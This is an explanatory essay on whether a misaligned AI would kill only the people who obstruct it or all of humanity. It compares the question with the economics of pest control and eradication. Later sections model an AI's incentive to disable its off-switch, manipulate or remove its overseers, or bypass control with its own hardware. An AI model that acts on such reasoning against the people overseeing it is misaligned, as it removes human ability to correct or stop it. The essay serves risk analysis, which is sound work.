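# Would an AI pursuing a goal eliminate humanity, or only the humans who obstruct it?

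## The question, the terms and the range of outcomes

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a system with almost any goal would have reason to act against people who could stop it. They agree much less about whether that reason would apply only to the few people who control the off switch, to everyone who might one day try to use it, or to all of humanity. The question concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. The answer determines whether the loss of human control over the world would also mean the death of most or all humans.

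The dispute lies between two short answers. One is that an AI far more capable than humans would treat people much as people treat ants. People kill the ants that get into a kitchen but leave nearly all the others alone, and nobody has tried to rid the world of them. On this view, the AI would remove obstructors (people who are hindering its goal or are in a position to do so, for example by shutting it down) and would have no reason to bother with anyone else. The premise about how people treat pests can be checked against the record of pest control.

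The other answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. He drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The printed chapter describes an AI that neither hates nor loves a person and adds that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." If that is right, being harmless would not protect anyone, because harmless people are still made of material the AI can use.

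### Where the two images come from

The physicist Stephen Hawking did much to popularize the ant comparison. Reddit invited questions for him in July 2015, and his replies appeared on 8 October in Hawking (2015), *Science AMA Series*. One questioner asked what to teach students interested in AI. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". As an illustration, he wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably has nothing against ants, but if an anthill stands in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." The full exchange is in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

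Hawking's ants die because the reservoir covers the ground they live on, not because they obstruct the project, which makes his example closer to Yudkowsky's atoms than to the kitchen. But a dam drowns only the ants in one valley, so the image can support either answer, depending on how much of the Earth one assumes the AI's project would cover. Yudkowsky had earlier used an insect comparison to illustrate a gap in power, not whom the stronger side would choose to kill. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he remarks that popular stories favour a hostile AI too weak to "instantly squash the heroes like bugs".

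The idea behind the atoms line predates the chapter. In March 1999, Billy Brown wrote in an email discussion that he could not see a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) caring about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why not. He said that if the AI would be better off with those atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless its makers had ensured that it was ethical. The exchange is preserved in Brown's reply (1999).

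Yudkowsky's version depends on a strong technological assumption, that the AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system without opposition. He argues that such a rearrangement is fatal unless the AI specifically considers what its plans do to living things when choosing among them. In a later exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost because the AI gives up whatever else it could have made from the same matter. How large that cost would be, and whether an AI would accept it, are separate questions.

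### Goals, and the steps that serve almost any goal

Both answers rely on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones. For example, drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so an observer can predict the stop without knowing where a driver is going. The example comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

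The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first stated the claim in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He presented it in a talk the following month, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), works through the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly by its own measure, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines. Because space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, it will try to get more of them, with no built-in concern for who gets hurt. The drives to survive and to acquire resources both follow from the goal of playing chess, without anyone having given them to the robot.

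Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel and sometimes resist. He argued instead that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because having them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

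Bostrom attached limits to this thesis. An agent may find that gathering more resources is not worth the trouble if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar strength. The thesis also predicts what an agent will aim at, but not the particular steps it will take. Critics dispute how well the whole argument fits the AI systems that people actually build.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom argues that an AI whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. A footnote adds that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The first clause corresponds to the answer that an AI would eliminate only the humans who obstruct it, and the second to the answer that it would eliminate everyone. Only some people are threats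 at any given time, and an AI can often end a threat without killing anyone, by taking away the means of carrying it out. But everyone is always made of matter that an AI could use. Bostrom says his imagined AI would turn on people if it expected to get more decimals of pi by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate. Most of the dispute is about whether that comparison would favour destruction.

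### Malice, indifference and slight concern

Neither answer requires an AI that hates people. Hawking attributed the danger to an AI's competence, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes it to indifference. The two explanations are compatible, because a very capable system pursues its goal thoroughly and nothing in the goal keeps it from harming people.

For any group of people, let *v* be the value that the AI places on the group's survival for its own sake. Let *b* be how much the group's death would advance the AI's other goals, compared with the best available plan that leaves the group alive. An AI that weighs its options consistently will kill the group if *b* is greater than *v*.

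For a malicious AI, *v* is negative, so it would kill people even if doing so set back its other goals somewhat. An indifferent AI places no value, positive or negative, on whether humans live, so *v* is zero and it kills people if *b* is positive. Any gain is enough, which is why Bostrom could write "however slightly" in 1999. An AI with slight concern has a small preference for humans to survive, so *v* is a little above zero. It spares people whenever *b* is less than *v*, so the outcome depends on the sizes of *b* and *v*, which nobody has measured.

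In these terms, the ant answer and the atoms answer share an assumption about *v*, that the AI is indifferent, but differ on *b*. In the ant answer, *b* is positive for obstructors and zero or negative for everybody else, because hunting down harmless people takes effort and yields nothing. In the atoms answer, *b* is positive for everybody. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, frames the disagreement as whether such an AI might spare people it doesn't care about simply because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them.

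### Five outcomes

Several possibilities lie between the two short answers. They appear below in order of the number of deaths.

1. The AI leaves people alone. It pursues its goal elsewhere or alongside them, and humans go on running their own affairs.
2. The AI manages people without killing them. It takes control of whatever they could use against it, such as weapons, computers or power supplies, and they live within limits that it sets.
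3. The AI carries out selective removal. It kills obstructors or otherwise puts them out of action for good, and other people stay alive.
4. Mass death occurs, but some people survive. The deaths might come from an attack, or from the collapse of the systems that supply food, water and power.
5. Humanity goes extinct. Extinction covers the death of all humans from any cause. Extermination is the narrower term for an AI killing all of them deliberately.

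The ant answer implies selective removal, or perhaps management if restraining the humans who obstruct the AI takes fewer resources than killing them. The atoms answer implies extinction as a side effect, since on Yudkowsky's account the AI need not have any aim that concerns humans.

Mass death with survivors should be listed separately because killing the last people may be much harder than killing the first several billion. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an entry in a question-and-answer guide, reports this as a common argument among participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. They argued that large populations in remote and harsh places could survive a nuclear or biological strike, and that an AI might not bother to pursue them. The second point applies the ant answer to the survivors of a catastrophe.

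Two further terms describe who holds power, not who is alive. Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Takeover means that misaligned AIs take effectively all power from humans without their agreement. A takeover disempowers people by definition, but disempowerment can also happen gradually, if people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

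Disempowerment can accompany every listed outcome except the one in which the AI leaves people alone, where humans by definition keep control of their own affairs. People managed by an AI may be safe and well fed but have no say in what happens to them. Selective removal eliminates the people best able to resist, so those who remain may never be able to reverse what the AI has done. After mass death, the survivors may lack the numbers and industry to resist the AI, although they could regain control if it also broke down. If humans go extinct, they may have lost control years before the last deaths or only at that moment.

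Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic distinguishes exterminating humanity from taking control of its future. In one scenario, AIs defeat humans in a war and wipe them out. In another, they come to dominate the world economy and gain effective control of the future, which he also counts as a catastrophe if their goals are worthless by human standards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar distinction in its sequence of steps. The AI hides copies of itself, builds factories that no human controls, and then removes people's ability to interfere, for example by preventing them from setting off nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. It seeks resources on a large scale only later. Killing people is one way to remove their ability to interfere, and the sequence leaves open whether the AI would choose it.

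Public discussion often blurs these differences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who give the same probability may therefore disagree about how many humans would die.

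### What the question assumes

The question makes sense only if the AI has goals in Omohundro's sense, meaning that it takes the actions most likely to bring about some result. It need not have feelings or consciousness, and its internal workings do not matter. If a system answered queries and aimed at nothing beyond them, no humans would count as obstructing it.

The question also assumes that the AI's goals are misaligned. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis, so high intelligence alone would not make an AI benevolent. Caplan, who was arguing the other side, accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not show that the AIs companies build will have bad goals, and Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce one that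 values human welfare. The likelihood of misalignment greatly affects the overall risk, but not whom a misaligned AI would kill.

Finally, the AI must be able to prevail against human opposition. That ability doesn't settle what the AI would choose to do, and Yudkowsky's chapter warns against inferring one from the other, a mistake he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. The AI's options also depend on how much power it has. An AI that could rebuild the solar system within weeks has different options from one that controls the world's governments but still needs people to run the power stations. Yudkowsky sketched a route to the first kind of power in which the AI works out how proteins fold, emails orders to DNA laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build up to molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that this would take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding, and he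 acknowledged that he had made the scenario up. Present systems are well short of either kind of power. According to Axios's summary, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, escaping oversight and resisting shutdown.

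## When people control a pest and when they eradicate it

The ant answer assumes that people kill pests only where the pests get in their way. Research on when to treat pests and when to stop mostly supports this assumption. Farmers leave pests alone when killing them would cost more than it saves. But the same reasoning has led governments to try to eradicate some species from whole countries, so the comparison with AI depends on why people don't try to eradicate the others.

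### The economic injury level

In the 1950s some entomologists worried that farmers were spraying too much insecticide. Heavy spraying favoured resistant insects, left residues and killed species that did no harm, and pest numbers could rebound afterwards. Stern and colleagues responded in 1959 with the economic injury level, which they defined as "the lowest population density that will cause economic damage." They gave no formula for economic damage, and more than ten years passed before anyone published a calculated level. Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986), in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, review that history and give this equation:

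EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

- *C* is the cost of treatment per hectare.
- *V* is the market value of the crop per tonne.
- *I* is the injury that each insect does to the plants, such as the share of leaf area eaten for each insect per square metre.
- *D* is the yield lost for each unit of that injury.
- *K* is the share of the pest population that the treatment removes.

The equation comes from setting the cost of treatment equal to the damage it prevents. Suppose treatment costs $30 a hectare and kills 90% of the insects, and the crop sells for $200 a tonne. Suppose also that the farmer loses 0.05 tonnes a hectare for each insect per square metre, a figure that combines *I* and *D*. Each insect per square metre does $10 of damage per hectare, of which treatment would prevent $9. Dividing $30 by $9 gives a threshold of about 3.3 insects per square metre.

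At two insects per square metre, the farmer would spend $30 to save $18, so the farmer doesn't treat the field. At five, the farmer spends $30 to save $45. Treatment leaves one insect in ten alive, or 0.5 per square metre, and a second round would save only $4.50. The farmer therefore stops, despite placing no value on the remaining insects. In the notation used earlier for an AI, *v* is zero and *b* is the damage prevented minus the cost of treatment. Below the threshold, *b* is negative only because of that cost.

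Some insects do no damage. Plants can often tolerate light injury, and some yield more after it. Pedigo and colleagues call the point at which losses begin the damage boundary, and treatment below it is never worthwhile. But waiting until losses arrive is too late, so entomologists recommend treating at the economic threshold, which is usually set somewhat below the economic injury level to keep a growing population from reaching that level. In practice, farmers kill insects to prevent the damage they expect.

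The method works badly where people refuse to put a price on the damage. As farmdoc daily (2018) points out, no level of infection from malaria-carrying mosquitoes is tolerable, so there is no threshold to calculate. The equation also omits harm to bystanders unless somebody adds it. Teaching material from the University of Florida describes a version by Higley and Wintersteen that adds an environmental cost to *C*, and notes that commercial estimates often lack one. In the example, an environmental cost of $15 a hectare would raise the threshold from 3.3 insects per square metre to 5. The farmer would then spray less often for the sake of the environment, though not for the sake of the pest.

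### When eradication is worth attempting

Control has no end date. The manager kills part of the population, it recovers, and the manager kills part of it again. Eradication means removing every wild individual from a defined area, permanently and by a fixed date. Two Australian government scientists proposed six conditions for choosing it in the mid-1990s, and Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set them out as follows:

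1. Managers remove animals faster than the population can replace them, at every density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. The methods put every breeding animal at risk.
4. Managers can detect animals when very few are left.
5. The benefits exceed the costs by more than they would under continuing control, after discounting.
6. The public and the law allow it.

An eradication campaign fails if any of the first three conditions is not met. The other three determine whether eradication, when feasible, is better than control.

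The first condition is hard to meet because survivors of a cull have more food and breed faster. Bomford and O'Brien cite annual growth of 86% in culled populations of feral pigs and 75% in those of feral goats. The cost of finding each animal also rises as numbers fall, often exponentially, and money runs short because the few remaining animals do little harm. *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, from Landcare Research in New Zealand, advises managers to also ask who has already succeeded against the same pest in similar circumstances.

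Eradication costs a great deal at the start and saves money every year afterwards, so the fifth condition is more likely to be met when the manager gives more weight to the future. Bomford and O'Brien illustrate this with a hypothetical campaign that costs $16 a hectare each year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 a hectare every year for ever. Without discounting, the campaign may pay for itself within 30 years. At a discount rate of 10% it never does, because the benefits are worth only $80 today, even if they begin at once, while the costs are worth about $98. At a rate of 1%, the benefits would be worth $800 and the costs about $152.

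They concluded that no widespread pest in Australia was likely to meet the conditions nationally. At the time, they knew of no successful eradication campaign against a well-established introduced vertebrate on any continent.

### Four campaigns

Feral goats on Raoul Island, off New Zealand, show how difficult and expensive it is to remove the last animals. The island covers only 2,943 hectares and no goats could walk in from elsewhere, but the campaign took 12 years. Goats that survived one year's cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the recovering vegetation hid them better and fed them well enough to double their birth rate. The last five cost $10,000 each to remove, and hunters spent 1,000 days finding the final one. Elsewhere, managers have fitted a captured goat with a radio collar and released it to lead them to the others. This works because goats seek company, but it fails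 with feral pigs, which are less sociable.

The eradication of muskrats in Britain depended more on isolation. A campaign in Scotland succeeded against a separate population of fewer than 5,000, whereas campaigns failed in continental Europe, where the species was widespread. The British trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters, native birds and thousands of water voles.

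The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. Governments have fought it by breeding flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from aircraft. A female generally mates only once, and if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs do not hatch. Suppose sterile males compete equally with wild ones and the wild population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation. With 1 million wild males and 9 million sterile ones, one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation is half as large. After a second release of 9 million, about one mating in 19 is fertile, and the number of wild males falls to roughly 130,000. Two more releases of the same size reduce it to under 10,000 and then to about 50. Unlike goat hunting, this method becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer, because the released males find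 the last females themselves. But if the first release were only 3 million, one mating in four would be fertile and the wild population would grow by a quarter.

The US Department of Agriculture declared every state but Texas free of the fly in 1966, and Texas in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). Between those declarations, US cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America and stopped at the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia. The United States and Panama released sterile flies there continuously instead of trying to clear South America. This cost the US about $20 million a year from 2012.

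In 2023 the fly got past the barrier. Nobody has established why, but the suggested causes listed by the Congressional Research Service include a doubling of cattle in the area since 2006 and a possible decline in the factory strain. The fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and Texas in June 2026. That month the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said the country could contain the fly but would need a couple of hundred million more sterile flies a week to eradicate it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US's screwworm fix is still a year away, risking more spread*.

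Only a handful of new screwworm cases appeared in August and September. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M University, attributed this to weather that was too hot and dry for the flies, though containment had seemed to be working (Texas Public Radio, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, 2026). By 29 November, 191 infested animals had been recorded in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month (KEDT, *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge*, 2026).

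Sterile flies are still in short supply. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) puts production in Panama and Mexico at about 150 million a week, and Texas Public Radio puts it at about 200 million. In the 1960s, 500 million a week were used. The US government committed about $1 billion to fighting the screwworm between the 2024 financial year and May 2026, fifty times the old annual cost of the barrier. Some experts told Reuters that pushing the fly back to Panama could take a decade. For now, all the sterile flies go to northern Mexico and the United States, while southern Mexico and Central America rely on surveillance and treatment.

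New Zealand is attempting the most ambitious of the four. Predator Free 2050 aims to rid the country of its most damaging introduced predators, and the strategy that the NZ Department of Conservation launched in March 2026 covers rats, possums, mustelids (stoats and their relatives) and now feral cats. Bomford and O'Brien thought that eradicating feral cats was probably impossible wherever people keep cats as pets, since pets escape or get released. The department received close to 3,400 submissions on the strategy, and over 90% backed better management of feral cats. But the department's *Review of progress against the Predator Free 2025 goals* counts only two of the seven goals as achieved.

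The current work proceeds district by district. NZ Department of Conservation's *Wellington Te Whanganui-a-Tara to lead next phase of Predator Free 2050* (2026) announces $5.5 million over five years for 18,500 hectares in and around the capital, and New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announces funding for a similar effort in the largest city. In much of the country, managers still control pests rather than eradicate them, sometimes to an explicit threshold. Rats must leave prints in fewer than about 5% of tracking tunnels before the kōkako, a rare forest bird, begins to breed, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Rat-free forest offers rare boost for kōkako north of Rotorua* (2026). The project it describes reached zero across more than 700 hectares, which its organisers called uncommon.

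### Who dies in a treated area, and why others survive

These campaigns target places far more often than individual animals. Traps set for muskrats also catch water voles. *Ups and downs of rare forest bird revealed* (NZ Department of Conservation, 2026) reports that the department spread the poison 1080 from the air across 600,000 hectares of the South Island over six months. Managers choose a forest because it holds threatened birds, and the poison kills rats there whether or not they would have raided a nest. Similarly, people who poison ants in a kitchen do not first check which ants have been eating the sugar.

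So killing only the pests that get in the way usually means killing all the pests, and some other animals, in the places people care about. An AI that was selective in this way would spare people who live far from anything it wants to protect, but not harmless people who live next to a data centre.

The animals outside the treated area mostly survive because removing them would cost too much. The people who spent 1,000 hunter days on one goat clearly wanted it gone. Where removal is cheap enough and likely to last, managers often go through with it, which is why so many of the successes are on islands. They sometimes try even when they are likely to fail. Bomford and O'Brien mention 27 supposedly successful eradications of insects in California, 15 of which were of the same fruit fly. The screwworm survives in South America because the countries paying for the campaign settled for a barrier,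 not because they had any regard for the fly.

There are exceptions. Australia exports the meat of feral pigs, so some people would be worse off if the pigs disappeared. Opponents of killing goats on San Clemente Island, off California, sued the US Navy, which was left with nonlethal methods that did not work. In both cases people valued the animals, either for their use or for their own sake. Whether an AI would value people in either way is a separate question from whether it would have the resources to eradicate them.

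### From pests to people

The economic injury level carries over to an AI fairly easily. *C* becomes what the AI would give up to deal with a group of people. *V* × *I* × *D* becomes how much of its goal the AI expects to lose for each person it leaves free to interfere, and *K* becomes the share of that interference its action would prevent. For most people the expected loss might be close to zero, in which case the ant answer follows.

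But the equation treats every insect as equally harmful, and people differ in how much they could obstruct an AI. A technician who can cut the power to a data centre may be a greater obstacle than a million people who cannot. People also have names, jobs and phones, so an AI could single out the technician far more easily than a farmer could single out one beetle. Both differences favour selective removal that is more precise than any pest control.

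If an AI kills the technician and others find out, people who had been harmless may also turn against it. *I* then rises for the survivors as their number falls, which does not happen among pests in a sprayed field. An AI could avoid this reaction by keeping the killing secret, or by taking control of the power switch and leaving the technician alive.

The eradication conditions apply to the more extreme plan, extermination. Each has a rough counterpart.

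| Condition for eradicating a pest | Counterpart for an AI trying to exterminate humanity |
|---|---|
| Removal outpaces breeding | The AI kills people faster than births replace them |
| No reinvasion | No humans arrive from outside the area attacked |
| Every breeding animal is at risk | The AI's methods reach bunkers, submarines and remote settlements |
| Survivors are detectable | The AI can find small groups that are trying to hide |
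| Benefits exceed those of control | Killing everyone serves the AI's goal better than restraining or watching the survivors |
| The public accepts it | Nobody able to stop the AI objects |

Humans would easily meet the first condition because they breed far more slowly than goats or flies, so even a slow campaign could keep the population falling. The condition is harder to meet if the AI wants to remove only obstructors, because existing people can become obstructors. A government that loses one technician can train another in months, and a bystander can become an opponent in an afternoon. Selective removal could therefore turn into the endless control that Bomford and O'Brien describe, unless the AI also took away the equipment that new obstructors would need. Pest managers do something comparable when they fence an area instead of killing the animals outside it.

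If an AI clears people from only one region, it risks reinvasion, since others could move in from neighboring regions. Attacking everywhere at once removes this problem because there is no outside population to return. The nearest equivalent to reinvasion would then be survivors building a rival AI.

The third and fourth conditions would be harder to meet with humans than the comparison suggests. Raoul Island's goats learned to avoid hunters through repeated culls. Humans can infer a danger before it reaches them, warn one another by radio, store food and seal doors. They can also retaliate against the AI's power supply or computers, so *C* must include the damage people do during the campaign. If the attempt failed, the AI would face an alerted enemy, possibly one with nuclear weapons, whereas a failed attempt to eradicate rats wastes money. The AI would also have no earlier success against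 humans to learn from.

On the other hand, people seek each other's company at least as much as goats do, and a captured phone might help locate them as well as a radio collar would. The screwworm campaign also shows that the last individuals don't always take the most effort to eliminate, because nobody has to search for them if the method spreads through the population by itself. A contagious disease would only partly work this way, because transmission tends to break down when the survivors are few and scattered, and people can isolate themselves on purpose.

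The fifth condition depends on what the AI wants from the campaign. Bomford and O'Brien quote a warning that, if the aim is eradication, "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure," though it may be a great success if the aim is control. For an AI concerned only with interference, a scattered 1% with no industry would be like the half an insect per square metre that the farmer leaves alone. An AI that hardly discounted the future might think differently, because survivors could rebuild over centuries and it would give those centuries nearly full weight, as in the Australian example with a 1% discount rate. It would also count human habitat as a loss if it had its own use for the land, and the economic injury level leaves out that loss.

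Public acceptance has the weakest counterpart in an AI takeover. The goats on San Clemente had human defenders who could go to court. After a takeover, the humans who objected would belong to the targeted population, and no court could restrain the AI. Only the AI's own preferences, or those of other powerful AIs, could do so.

The comparison is weakest on cost. Human restraint towards pests reflects what hunters, aircraft and poison cost today, and an AI with cheap robots and many copies of itself to direct them might pay far less. In the worked example, cutting the cost of treatment from $30 a hectare to three cents lowers the threshold for treatment from about 33,000 insects per hectare to about 33. But cheap labour would also make it cheaper to guard a power station, confiscate weapons or watch every survivor. Lower costs therefore remove one reason for leaving people alive, but they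 don't by themselves make extermination the cheapest way to stop people interfering. Which plan is cheaper depends on whether the cost of killing the last people falls faster than the cost of coexisting with them.

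## Why a goal gives an AI reason to remove those who can stop it

A farmer compares the cost of spraying with the damage the insects would do. For an AI, the damage is what it expects to lose because people might stop it. The argument that this expected loss gives almost any AI a reason to act against people has four steps.

1. The AI's goal takes time to achieve, and the AI has to keep running, with the same goal, until then.
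2. If people switch the AI off or change its goal, it will achieve less of the goal it has now.
3. Some people are able to do this, and might.
4. So, other things being equal, the AI can expect to achieve more if those people become less able or less willing to intervene.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls the power to stop an AI or alter its goal a veto, and divides it into capacity and propensity. Capacity is whether people can physically intervene, because a switch exists and somebody can throw it. Propensity is how likely they are to intervene. An AI could reduce both without killing anyone. It could reduce capacity by locking operators out of a control system, and propensity by persuading them that nothing is wrong.

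The four steps have exceptions. An AI that can finish its task in seconds, or start a process that continues without it, loses little if someone switches it off later. The conclusion also holds only if all else is equal, which it may not be, because the people who can switch an AI off may also supply its electricity. The steps also don't establish how large the expected loss is. If it is tiny, or if every way of reducing it would set the AI's goal back more than it helps, the AI does best to accept the veto.

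### What ending human control is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives formulas for the comparison. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the model, the AI earns a reward *r* on each time step that it runs and nothing after a shutdown. People shut it down with probability *p* on each step. The AI also discounts the future, so a reward one step away is worth *g* times as much as the same reward now, where *g* is between 0 and 1.

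If the AI stays under human control, its expected reward is *r* now, plus *g*(1 − *p*)*r* for the next step, plus *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r* for the one after, and so on. The series adds up to:

Value under oversight = r / (1 − g(1 − p))

The alternative is an action that Saklakov calls "confront". The AI pays a one-time cost *C*, earns nothing on that step, and then collects *r* on every later step with no risk of shutdown:

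Value after confrontation = −C + g × r / (1 − g)

The difference between the two values is the confrontation incentive. Setting *r* to 1 gives these results for three of Saklakov's cases.

| Discount factor *g* | Shutdown chance *p* | Value under oversight | Value after confrontation | Confrontation pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 − *C* | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 − *C* | 3.74 |
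| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 − *C* | never |

The patient AI in the first row would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown. The impatient AI in the last row faces a 50% risk on every step, but it would not confront humans even if its only loss were the reward it missed while doing so, because it values that reward more than the future reward it would secure. When confrontation brings no other loss, an AI gains from it if *g* is above (1 − √*p*)/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.91 for a shutdown risk of 1%.

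Saklakov uses "confront" to cover disabling the off-switch, evading oversight and using force, so the 48.75 is the value of ending human control, not of killing anyone. The earlier *b* counts only what killing would add to the best non-lethal plan. If an AI could secure its future equally well by copying itself to computers its operators cannot reach, its incentive to confront them could be very large while *b* was zero or negative, even for killing the operators.

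In Saklakov's model, confrontation also always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability *s*, and failure leads to immediate shutdown, the value of trying becomes 99*s* − *C*. With the first row's figures and *C* = 0, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above about 51%. With *C* = 10, it needs about 61%. Saklakov also holds the cost *C* fixed, so his AI either confronts at once or never does. He acknowledges that the analysis becomes more complicated if waiting raises the chance of success or lowers *C*. An AI in that position might cooperate for a long time first.

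If people fear that an AI will confront them, their response can give it more reason to do so. If worried operators raised the shutdown risk from 1% to 10% per step, the patient AI's value under oversight would fall from about 50 to 9, and it would accept a loss of nearly 90 to escape. Saklakov argues that if the AI's incentive to confront people is zero or positive and both sides know it, no stable peace exists, because people do better by shutting the AI down first. He adds that strong institutional controls could make the incentive negative by making a takeover likely to fail or to bring the AI large losses.

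### Overseers and everyone else

Saklakov treats humanity as a single authority with a single shutdown probability. Comparing selective removal with extermination requires dividing that risk between groups, so the example below extends his model with invented numbers. Of the 1% risk on each step, 0.9 percentage points come from overseers, such as the AI's operators and regulators, and 0.1 from everyone else. The table shows the value of continued operation before subtracting anything the AI would lose by acting.

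| Whose power the AI ends | Remaining risk per step | Value if *g* = 0.99 | Value if *g* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| Everyone's except the overseers' | 0.009 | 53 | 110 |
| Only the overseers' | 0.001 | 91 | 909 |
| Everyone's | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

With *g* at 0.99, ending the overseers' power adds about 41, and ending everyone else's power as well adds only about 9 more. Clark assumes that frontier AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. On those figures, the AI gains nearly two million times as much per overseer as per other person. An AI that had to spend resources on removing each person would stop after the overseers, much as the farmer stops when few insects are left.

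A more patient AI has the opposite priorities. At *g* = 0.9999, ending the overseers' power adds about 810, while ending everyone else's power afterwards adds more than 9,000. The first AI gives a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, while the more patient AI gives that weight to a reward 10,000 steps away. Over 10,000 steps, a risk of one in a thousand per step is almost certain to end its work. With these invented risks, the two gains are equal when *g* is about 0.9988. The ant answer therefore requires both a world in which most people are nearly harmless and an AI that either doesn't care too much about the distant future or can't easily remove the last of the risk.

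Even the patient AI gains by ending people's power to interfere, but it might do this by controlling computers and weapons instead of killing billions of people. The illustration also holds the smaller risk fixed, although removing only the people who obstruct the AI could lead others to obstruct it.

### Alternatives to removal

Clark compares four responses that an AI could make to people who hold a veto over it.

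- **Compliance** means accepting the risk. It costs nothing to attempt and provokes nobody.
- **Indispensability** means becoming so useful that people don't want to switch the AI off. It diverts effort from the goal, and people may build substitutes.
- **Influence** means changing what people believe or want so that they are less likely to intervene. It can range from honest negotiation to manipulation, and it takes time and risks exposure.
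- **Removal** means destroying or disabling people's power to intervene. If it fails, it is the response most likely to provoke the shutdown that the AI was trying to avoid.

He measures each response against compliance. With his symbols simplified, the net gain is:

Net gain = (chance of success × what success recovers) − cost of trying − (chance of provoking people × extra loss if provoked)

Compliance scores zero by definition, so an AI would choose removal only if it scored above zero and above the other two active responses. Clark does not claim to know which response would score highest, because nobody has measured the quantities. He notes that employees and firms face a similar choice with the people they answer to. They rarely remove those people, but they often lobby them or make themselves hard to replace. He takes this as a reason to worry about quieter ways of escaping control.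 It is also some evidence against expecting violence whenever one party has power over another.

How much an AI would gain by removing people depends on whom it removes. If it destroyed humanity, it would lose whatever people supply, including power, hardware and maintenance. Clark shows that if this loss is greater than the loss from living with the veto, removing humanity is worse than complying, even if removal takes no resources and is certain to succeed. In the illustration with *g* at 0.99, living with the veto cuts what the AI could achieve by about half. If the death of all humans would cut its output by more than half, it would do better to accept the 1% risk. Removing only the overseers would bring it close to 91, because the 20,000 or so overseers do not run the world's power stations and chip factories.

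Clark draws the same distinction. An AI that depends on human inputs has a reason not to remove humanity but little reason to spare its overseers. In his account, the overseers' protection comes from the chance that people will detect an attempt to remove them and respond severely. Both protections can weaken, because a more capable AI may need fewer human inputs and an AI confident of success would have no reason to fear punishment. His formula also covers only one decision at a time, so it leaves out an AI that first uses influence to make people less watchful and then removes them.

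He also mentions bypass, in which the AI arranges its own computers and power supply so that nobody can stop it. Bypass harms no one directly and could draw less attention than manipulation or force. If it worked, the people who had controlled the AI could no longer obstruct it, and it would gain nothing more by acting against them unless they could threaten its new equipment.

### Overseers under a benevolent goal

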